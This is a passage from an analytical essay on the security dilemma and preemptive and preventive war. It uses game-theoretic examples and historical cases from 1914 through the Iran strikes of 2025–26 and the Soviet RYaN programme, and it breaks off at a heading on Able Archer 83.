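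The main weakness of this scheme is that governments act on what they believe about the balance, which they often misjudge. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare showed that defenders did. In the 1930s Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, but in 1940 Germany conquered France in six weeks.

### States that want more than safety

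The example above assumed that both governments like mutual restraint best. Suppose instead that one of them values arming alone at 5, because it wants its neighbour's land. Arming is now worth 2 + 3*p* to it, which is more than the 4*p* it expects from restraint, whatever the value of *p*. No amount of reassurance will make this government restrain itself, because it does best by arming when its neighbour does not.

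An outside observer sees a greedy state and an insecure state both buying weapons, but the right response to each is different. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, writes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's forces and showing resolve. The same policy may increase the fear that drives an insecure state.

People who worry most about weakness have strong historical evidence. British leaders in the 1930s thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis, a leading theorist of the security dilemma, concedes that sensitivity to it made them more likely to misjudge him. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. A clearer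 American commitment might have prevented that war.

Some states don't fit either description, because they seek safety through expansion. A government may believe that it can be safe only if it has a larger army than its neighbour or controls the countries along its border. Jervis argues that conciliating such a state can be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even if its motives are defensive. He calls the hardest cases "deep" security dilemmas, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but some other obstacle, such as technology or the amount of safety each demands, prevents a settlement.

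A motive can also look offensive until one traces it further back. Khrushchev may have put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to increase pressure on the Western position in Berlin. But he probably wanted that pressure for largely defensive reasons, to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany.

### How a peaceful state might prove it

Costly signals are the most promising way to tell the two types apart while there is still time to act. Besides arms cuts, Charles Glaser and others have proposed passing up an easy chance to expand and choosing weapons mainly useful for defence. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that such signals work only if trustworthy states are willing to take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

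Andrew Kydd's model has two stages. Each state chooses whether to cooperate on a smaller matter, sees what the other did, and then chooses again on a larger one. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a set of payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a peaceful state and 1 to a hostile one. Cheating a partner who cooperates is worth 1 to a peaceful state and 2 to a hostile one. For both types, mutual hostility is worth 0 and being cheated is worth −1. In the first stage, all the payoffs shrink by a factor, *a*.

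Suppose each side thinks there is a one in four chance that the other is peaceful. A hostile state that pretends to be friendly in the first stage gives up *a*, whoever it is facing. In return, it has a one in four chance of cheating a trusting partner later, which is worth 2, so pretending gains it 0.5 on average. It will therefore not pretend if *a* is above 0.5. A peaceful state that cooperates in the first stage gains *a* if its partner is peaceful and loses *a* if its partner is hostile, an average loss of half of *a*. It also has a one in four chance of full cooperation later, which again adds 0.5 on average, so it will cooperate as long as *a* is below 1. If *a* is between 0.5 and 1, meaning the first matter is more than half as important as the second but less than equally important, only peaceful states will cooperate on it, and each side learns whether the other is peaceful or hostile.

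In Kydd's model such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, but with these payoffs it is very narrow when trust is low. If the chance that the other side is peaceful is one in ten, *a* must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. A hostile state might make a slightly smaller gesture as a trick, and a peaceful state would not dare to make a slightly larger one. So frightened governments are hard to reassure even if they reason perfectly.

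Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play this game in a laboratory. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than expected. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing. Low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave, but there is little reason to think that officials who fear for their country would be more trusting.

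A frightened government can also doubt a signal because the other side could easily reverse it, a reason the model leaves out. Withdrawing troops by train offers little reassurance if the same trains can bring them back in a week.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. In early July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war.

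The case for mutual fear rests mainly on how quickly events moved in the last week before the war. Bismarck's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s had convinced most leaders that the next war would be short and that attackers would win it. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. Germany lay between France and Russia and planned to defeat one before turning to the other, so it could not let Russia mobilise and wait to see what happened. Russian leaders could regard mobilisation as a precaution, but German planners saw it as leaving them little time to act.

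Jervis compares the fighting on land in the First World War with the war at sea. Governments knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in its harbour. When the war started, the same governments that hurried their armies across borders kept their navies on the defensive. This suggests that beliefs about the advantage of attacking, and not just hostility, explain the armies' haste.

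The best evidence for the other view comes from earlier in the crisis. Germany gave its promise weeks before Russia mobilised, knowing it might lead to a European war. Austria-Hungary wrote its ultimatum expecting Serbia to refuse, and declared war even though Serbia accepted most of the demands. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders were seeking world power. Some German generals also favoured a preventive war before Russia grew stronger. On the night of 29 July, after Grey had warned that Britain might not stay out, the German chancellor urged Vienna to accept mediation. An earlier, clearer warning might have had more effect.

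Jervis thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted to expand or to protect itself, because its leaders saw war as the best way to do both. He admits that his theory cannot easily explain why the same powers, with the same beliefs, had avoided war in several earlier crises, and writing in 2001 he doubted that scholars could settle the matter. The security dilemma seems to explain why a Balkan war became a European one within a week, but it explains much less well why Vienna chose the Balkan war or why Berlin encouraged it. In the weeks when they were making those decisions, firmness from Britain would probably have done more good than reassurance.

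### Russia and NATO before 2022

Alliances can alarm a neighbour as much as weapons do, as the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) points out. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the three Baltic states that had been part of the Soviet Union. In 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join. Russia fought a war with Georgia that summer, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

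Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) argues that the West misread Russian fear. Most people in NATO countries regard the alliance as defensive and think it absurd that anyone should feel threatened by it. To show why others might, the article uses the example of how Americans would react if China formed a defensive alliance with Canada and Mexico and trained soldiers there. It also quotes political scientist Stephen Walt, who says Russia might have valid reasons to see enlargement as threatening even if NATO has no aggressive plans, since an alliance that is harmless today may not stay so. The objection was already widely shared in Moscow in 2008, when the American ambassador, William Burns, warned Washington that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of all red lines for the Russian elite, and not only for President Putin.

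NATO did signal restraint. In 1997 it said it did not plan to station substantial combat forces permanently in its new member states, and in 2013 the US Army withdrew its last tanks from Germany. But Russian leaders had reasons to discount these gestures. The tanks could return, and between 1997 and 2013 NATO had bombed Serbia without the approval of the UN Security Council and the United States had left the treaty that limited missile defences.

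The timing of Russia's attacks does not fit this account well. When Russia took Crimea, Ukraine had a law that committed it to staying out of military alliances, and by 2021 it was still far from joining NATO. That summer Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and days before the invasion he described Ukraine as a creation of Soviet Russia. These arguments are about who should control Ukraine and would apply even if NATO did not exist. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Russia protested but did not attack, though this is weaker evidence because its army was already busy in Ukraine.

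*From Restraining to Deterring* (Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov, 2024), a report by Russian strategists that went to the country's leadership, describes Western "geopolitical aggression" as a possible existential threat to the state, one that nuclear weapons do not prevent. It proposes a "security belt" of neighbours that have no foreign bases or alliances and all show "basic loyalty to Russia". The strategists wrote after the invasion of Ukraine and had an interest in justifying it, but their view may well be sincere. It expresses both fear and a demand for control over other countries.

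Arguments about Russia and NATO often leave out Ukraine's own security dilemma. After Russia took some of its territory in 2014, Ukraine sought Western help more urgently, and Russia then pointed to that help as a threat. A firm promise to keep Ukraine out of NATO might have eased Russian fears of Western missiles and bases. It could not have satisfied a government that also required Ukraine's loyalty, which Ukraine could give only by surrendering much of its independence. The scale of the 2022 invasion is therefore better evidence of expansionist aims than of a misunderstanding, even though NATO's enlargement probably made Russian leaders more afraid.

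## Why a frightened state might strike first

A government that wants nothing its neighbour owns may still attack out of fear. The attack is preemptive if the government believes its neighbour is about to attack, as when an air force destroys enemy bombers while their crews are loading them. It is preventive if the government expects the neighbour to be stronger later. Bombing a half-built reactor is preventive, since the danger may be ten years away and may never arise.

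In *Striking First*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) accepts preemption in principle, as self-defence in a war that the enemy has in effect already begun, but rejects nearly all preventive war. He distinguishes them by the strength of the evidence, not by a deep moral difference. Troops massing on a border are some evidence of what a state will do next week, while a rival's growth is little evidence of what it will do in ten years. Governments often blur the distinction because "preemptive" sounds more like self-defence. The George W. Bush administration used the word for its planned war against Iraq, although nobody had seen Iraqi forces preparing to attack the United States.

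### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He illustrated the problem with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

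Suppose the harm to a government is 0 if peace holds, 60 if it strikes first, and 100 if the enemy strikes first. If *q* is the chance that the enemy will attack, the average harm from waiting is 100*q*, while the harm from striking is 60 whatever the enemy was planning. The government does better to strike once *q* passes 60%. If the enemy could retaliate so heavily that the harm from striking first rose to 95, the government would do better to strike only when *q* passed 95%, and hardly any intelligence report could justify that much confidence. This is the basic case for nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

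Even 60% is a high estimate of the chance of attack, and in most crises no cabinet would reach it. But mutual fear might push a much lower estimate past 60%. One government sees a small chance of attack and becomes a little more inclined to strike. The other notices and becomes more inclined to strike as well, which raises the first government's estimate again.

Schelling showed that this does not happen between two sides that reason calmly and understand each other's position. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or a mistake, and both know it. Since 20% is below the 60% at which striking first makes sense, neither needs to strike in self-defence. Each knows this about the other, so the chance stays at 20%. If the chance for one side is 70%, the other side should attack, and the first should foresee this and attack too. Fear therefore either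 adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain. Robert Powell, a political scientist who built formal models of crises, later argued that rational adversaries have no reason to spiral into war in this way.

In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the book that includes the paper as a chapter, Schelling describes three ways fear can still build on itself. The simplest is nervousness. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5% plus half of the other man's chance. Each chance raises the other until both settle at 10%. If the men are more nervous, and each adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 50%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until somebody shoots.

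Rising danger can make a committee more likely to order an attack even if every member is rational. Each minister would vote to attack at a different level of danger, and who attends a meeting is partly a matter of luck, so a majority for attack becomes more likely as the danger rises. Warning systems can have the same effect. A government that fears a surprise attack will tell its radar crews to accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to mistake a flock of birds for an attack and launch its own forces. This puts its rival in more danger and gives the rival reason to accept weaker evidence too.

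Real governments can panic, decide by committee and depend on radar, so the calm case is a poor guide to a crisis. But it does explain some of Schelling's odder advice. A government may gain by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system, because an enemy that does not fear a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. Similarly, two business partners who don't trust each other can put two padlocks on the vault, and if one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

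### When no division of the stakes is safe

War is destructive, so two governments could usually both do better by agreeing to a settlement that reflects the likely result of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do this even when they understand each other perfectly. One possible reason is that whoever strikes first gains an advantage.

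Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce cooperation by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting a war. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45, to whichever state moves first. Each will keep the peace if it gets at least 0.45, so any split between 45–55 and 55–45 is safe. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, each state needs 0.55, which no split can give both. At least one state will then gain by attacking first, even though war leaves the two with less in total than peace would.

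This extreme case may never have occurred. Fearon notes that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking, and that they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of safe bargains. An advantage to the attacker can even discourage war if it makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, because a government that cares most about survival will avoid that gamble.

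### The promise a rising state cannot keep

In Fearon's explanation of preventive war, a state may attack a rival because it knows the rival is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, since the promise might prevent an attack now. But once it is stronger, nobody can hold it to that promise, and it will have an incentive to demand more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even without a first-strike advantage or any misunderstanding.

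For example, two states might dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 each year. Both value each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it permanently if it fights now, but only a 0.3 chance from next year on. The most its rival can offer to avoid war is all of this year's benefit, followed next year by just enough to keep the declining state from fighting.

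| Assumptions | Value of war now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| War costs 7 | −1 | 1 |
| War costs 7, and defeat or submission means destruction (−10) | −5 | −8 |

In this example, a declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance next year. The winner gets a prize that yields 1 a year, which is worth 10 in total if each year's yield is valued at 0.9 times the previous year's. War costs each state 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the rival will then offer no more than 1. Even if the declining state receives this year's entire yield, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so it attacks. An equal split for ever would give each state 5, which is better than war for both, but the rival cannot commit itself to keeping that split once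 it is stronger.

At a cost of 7, war now is worth −1 to the declining state, and war next year would be worth −4. Next year it would therefore give in, which is worth 0. Waiting also lets it keep this year's benefit of 1, so waiting becomes better than fighting now. The higher cost of war leads to peace here because a state that gives in still survives.

In the last row, the declining state expects the rival to destroy it if it loses a war or submits. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 7, or −5. Next year, submitting is worth −10 and fighting is worth −11, so the state would submit. Waiting is therefore worth 1 − 0.9 × 10, or −8. The war does as much damage as before and its expected outcome is worse, but the government now prefers it because the fear of destruction lowers the value of waiting even more.

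The result depends heavily on how sure the government is. If losing a war would still mean destruction, but a rival that became dominant in peacetime might leave the weaker state alive, waiting is better when the chance of being left alive is more than one in three. Waiting is also better if the chance of winning now is below 45%. If the rival could destroy the attacker even after a successful first strike, war now is worth −10 at best, so waiting is again better. The example also assumes that the decline is certain and that the government knows the odds, but a frightened government may be wrong about both.

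The declining state in this theory may fear the peace terms it will later have to accept, rather than an attack. Fearon gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had also taken Saudi Arabia, it could have driven a hard bargain over oil. Before 1914, Russia was the rising state. It might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that there was little point in making it.

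A rising state can sometimes dissuade a frightened rival from attacking by giving up part of its gains. European powers in earlier centuries often let a rival take some territory when they took some themselves, which reduced the rival's reason to attack. A state could have a similar effect by visibly slowing a weapons programme. Such concessions work only if the rival can check what the state has given up.

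### Large and sudden shifts in power

Slow changes in power are much less dangerous than sudden ones. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the bargain breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than what both sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both governments care about the long run, the bargain breaks down when one side's chance of winning suddenly drops by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of it, no shift is large enough to break the bargain. This is the case in the second row of the table, and it assumes that a state that gives way will survive.

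Powell also shows that the preemptive and preventive problems are closely related. A government that could strike first but decides to talk instead gives its rival the opportunity to strike first. The government's chance of winning drops at once, as it could if the rival made a breakthrough in weapons, or perhaps in advanced AI.

The expense of deterrence may also tempt a government to attack. A state that has to keep a large army ready for decades may decide that one war would be cheaper. In Powell's account, this can lead to war even if neither side is getting stronger, and it gives governments a reason to look for cheaper defences.

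Better information does not always prevent war. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly to find out. After Germany took the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident that satisfying him would require concessions they would rather fight than make. Shortly before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. This war came closer as Britain understood Hitler better, which fits badly with the view that wars come mostly from states misreading each other.

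Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains why fighting starts but not how it makes a settlement possible. A limited victory doesn't solve the problem if the rival will recover and break its promises. A government that follows this logic has to keep attacking or destroy the rival altogether, which can turn a limited war into a total war.

### How often states have struck first

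Preemptive wars are rare. Betts reports that a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Betts thinks only the last was clearly right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel had called up reserves it could not keep away from their jobs for long without wrecking its economy, so waiting would have weakened it. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack. In 1950, China feared that American troops in Korea would move against it after reaching its border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have.

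One reason so few states have struck first out of fear is that doing so is politically damaging. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was anxious not to look like the aggressor, because he needed the support of socialists at home and hoped that Britain would stay out. Fearon notes that such concerns competed with the military case for haste until the end. Another reason is that mobilisation is often ambiguous, so leaders are rarely sure enough that an attack is coming to strike first.

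The count of only three such wars in a century is good evidence that fear of a surprise attack seldom starts a war on its own. It is less reassuring about nuclear war, because one of the three was the First World War, and nuclear-armed states have been through too few serious crises to show how often they would refrain from striking first. The count also leaves out near misses.

Preventive motives are much more common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Betts warns that most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something. These governments' explanations are therefore evidence that fear is a common motive, or at least a respectable one, but not that the danger was real.

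Betts found no past preventive war that he thought clearly worth fighting. The best candidate is a war France could have fought in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. France could have driven them out while Germany was still weak, which might have spared Europe the Second World War. Betts replies that Germany would still have been large and aggrieved, and that nobody in 1936 thought another war inevitable. According to an essay at the History News Network, such a war might not have counted as preventive anyway, since Hitler had already broken the treaty. The case is still a strong objection to the view that waiting is always wise.

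### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it could expect to lose that monopoly. Under the commitment problem, a state in that position should be tempted to attack, and some Americans were. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly argued for starting a war to secure peace, and General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, said he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Officials studied the idea again early in the Eisenhower administration, and Eisenhower rejected it.

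*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, identifies moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for restraint about striking first. The historian Gentile describes an American ideal of never striking first, which made leaders cryptic when they favoured preventive war, so support for it is hard to measure. A review roundtable at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, discusses Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think.

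Practical obstacles must also have discouraged the United States from striking first. In the late 1940s it had few atomic bombs and could not count on them to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army might have overrun western Europe in response. By the mid-1950s it had many more bombs, but Soviet bombers might have reached American cities. The United States never had the chance of an easy and certain victory, which would have tested its moral aversion to a first strike much more severely.

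### Why the United States did not attack China

American officials came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. The most detailed history of the episode, Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describes the growing alarm of President Kennedy and his advisers and the large intelligence effort that followed. American officials considered bombing and covert raids. They also discussed possible military action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents.

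Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites. The government's official history omits that passage. That summer Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to raise the Chinese nuclear programme with Khrushchev, but historians disagree about whether Kennedy had in mind a joint attack with the Soviets.

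The planning continued under President Johnson. The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options that included American nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. Officials also approached the Soviet Union, which was not interested. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it alone and without provocation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

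A State Department study had meanwhile disputed the main assumption behind a strike, that a Chinese bomb would change a great deal. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study concluded that the United States would remain far stronger even if China built intercontinental missiles, and that American forces would still mostly face border fighting and Chinese support for revolutions. It recommended keeping the existing policy of deterrence.

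According to another National Security Archive posting, the study accepted that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as protection against attack on its own territory, but a defensive weapon is much less alarming than one that lets China dominate Asia. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

In terms of the commitment problem, the study argued that the coming shift in power was too small to justify a war. It is hard to know how much the study mattered compared with the Soviet refusal and the risk of a wider war in Asia. Officials went on considering an attack for months, which suggests that the study alone did not settle the matter.

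Both threats later changed in ways the advocates of attack had not allowed for. Stalin died in 1953. In the early 1970s President Nixon made peace with Mao, who went from a dire threat to a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Betts takes this as proof that it was wise to wait. The cases do show how badly people can overestimate a rival's willingness to go to war, and how much can happen before a feared future arrives. But luck played some part. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, the survivors might have judged the people who wanted to attack in 1950 more favorably.

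### Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make bombs. The attack worked as planned and did not start a war. The History News Network essay calls both this attack and Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor "undoubtedly wise".

Betts doubts that the 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor achieved much. To build a bomb, Iraq also needed a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, or another to enrich uranium, and it is unclear whether Iraq was close to having either at the time. Within a decade it had developed the ability to enrich uranium. The strike may have delayed the Iraqi bomb, or it may have persuaded Saddam Hussein to try harder and hide the work better. In *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, Reiter (2006) looked at a wider set of such attacks and found that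 they generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Defenders of the strike on Osirak can argue that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that with a working reactor it might have had one. Nobody can rule this out. But defeat in the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the Iraqi programme. The raid at most delayed it, and the value of that delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. The surviving evidence on that is inconclusive.

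### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war in which the United States also struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel called its opening attack preemptive, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said it was meant to roll back a threat to Israel's survival. By the usual definitions it was preventive. American intelligence agencies had reported that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Iran has long denied wanting one. But Iran did have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for a bomb. With further enrichment, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs.

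President Trump declared the Iranian nuclear programme "obliterated". Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader in the first strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that Trump has long insisted that this second war was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but there was still no settlement in November. That month, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported an American strike on an Iranian missile site and Iranian attacks on Bahrain.

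The attacks did serious damage. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites (RTTNews, *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Supporters of the attacks can reasonably count this as a success, since a programme that isn't being rebuilt is further from a bomb than one that is running. Grossi also warned that satellites cannot replace inspectors on the ground, and that only diplomacy backed by inspections can prevent proliferation in the long term.

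Nobody outside Iran can say where the enriched uranium is. Inspectors have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran let inspectors into only the Bushehr power station, and that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. The agency cannot confirm that Iran has kept all its nuclear material in peaceful use, but it has not found that Iran is building a bomb.

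Iran says that normal inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack. This leaves the commitment problem much as Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe it. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it can't commit a future Iranian government to going without a bomb, and it may have given that government a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The governments that attacked Iran to keep it from getting a bomb now have less reliable information about its uranium than before the first strike.

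## Paranoid deterrence and the search for signs of attack

States keep their war plans secret, so a government that wants warning of an attack has to look for smaller signs, and how it interprets them depends partly on what it already believes.

"Paranoid deterrence" is not a standard term. Here it means deterrence whose forces, warning systems and plans rest on the worst assumption about a rival's intent. It has three marks:

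- Officials assume the worst about what the rival intends, and not only about what it is able to do.
- They gather evidence that could confirm this assumption and seldom look for evidence against it.
- They read reassurance as deception. If the rival withdraws troops, it must be trying to lull them.

A state can plan for the worst without being paranoid. A navy may keep submarines hidden at sea because a rival could attack its ports, even if its analysts think an attack very unlikely. Prudent planners keep such precautions separate from their forecast, and they can say what evidence would change that forecast. Paranoid officials can't name such evidence because they fit whatever the rival does to their belief that it will attack.

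It is a mistake to treat both troop movements and their absence as making war more likely. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 10%, and think the rival would move troops to the border 80% of the time before an attack and 20% of the time otherwise. If they see troops moving, the chance rises to about 31%. If they see none, it must fall, to under 3%. Analysts who suspect the rival is hiding its troops should treat a quiet border as only weak evidence of peace.

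### The surprises of 1941 and 1973

Too little suspicion can also be deadly. In the first half of 1941 Stalin received dozens of warnings from Soviet spies in Berlin and Tokyo and from Churchill that Germany was about to invade. He thought Hitler would not open a second front while Britain was undefeated, and he suspected the British of trying to drag him into their war. In March his head of military intelligence advised him to treat documents predicting war that spring as disinformation, probably British. A few days before the invasion, Stalin scrawled an obscenity on a report from a source inside the German air force. He did not let his border troops take up battle positions, because he feared this would provoke Germany. Germany attacked on 22 June, destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day and captured more than three million soldiers by the end of the year.

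Stalin distrusted Britain so much that he took accurate warnings of a German invasion for a British trick. A state that habitually reads evidence as deception can therefore miss a real attack, as well as imagine one that isn't coming.

Israel made a different mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could reach deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal that autumn, the analysts explained the build-up as an exercise. They had some reason to, because in May Israel had responded to similar signs with a costly partial mobilisation and no attack came. On 5 October the head of military intelligence still judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, and about 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

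The false alarm in May had made the real one harder to believe. Schelling worried that jumpy warning crews would provoke a war, but frequent false alarms can also lead a government to ignore warnings. Richard Betts, the critic of preventive war, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable for reasons like this.

### RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of nuclear attack

The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s remembered the German invasion of 1941 well. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had taken charge of Soviet arms production two weeks before it. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then the head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would look for signs of it worldwide, in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

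The fear had some basis. NATO had decided in 1979 to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners worried that these could destroy their command posts within minutes. From 1981 American ships and aircraft also probed the edges of Soviet territory more aggressively, partly to unsettle Moscow.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a list of things to watch. Officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings late at night. They were to find out where ministers would go in an evacuation, whether the authorities were slaughtering cattle and putting the meat in cold storage, and whether church leaders and bankers knew of any preparations. The list also included the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. A later catalogue that the KGB shared with East Germany had 292 indicators.

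Many of these signs were sensible to watch for, since a government that expected nuclear war probably would stock up on blood and move its ministers. But they also have ordinary causes. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is one in a thousand, and that a certain sign appears in 90% of the months before an attack and 30% of all other months. Seeing it raises the chance to three in a thousand. Seeing five such signs, each with a separate cause, would raise it to about 20%. But if one military exercise produces all five, they count as only one sign, and the chance is still three in a thousand. An analyst who counts them separately overestimates the chance of an attack more than sixtyfold.

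The KGB's reporting rules reinforced its headquarters' fears of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. But they had to report regularly on the signs they had been told to look for. An officer who reported no danger would have contradicted Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. Headquarters took the alarming reports as support for its fears and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later described the work as a waste of time that he had no power to refuse.

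If officers will send alarming reports whether or not an attack is coming, the reports are not evidence of an attack, however many there are. Headquarters could not easily know this, because the officers kept their doubts to themselves. Gordievsky's account has limits too, because he saw the programme mainly from London and had changed sides.

RYaN also had a computer model, which the KGB had been developing since the 1970s. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, it compared the power of the two countries using about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. The model fixed the United States at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or more and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

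This number measured relative strength, not whether anybody in Washington wanted a war. It could serve as a warning of attack only if one assumed that the United States would strike once it was strong enough. The people who built the model chose the weights themselves and had no past nuclear war to check them against. Because the data included the economy, years of poor Soviet growth could register as a rising danger of American attack.

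### Able Archer 83

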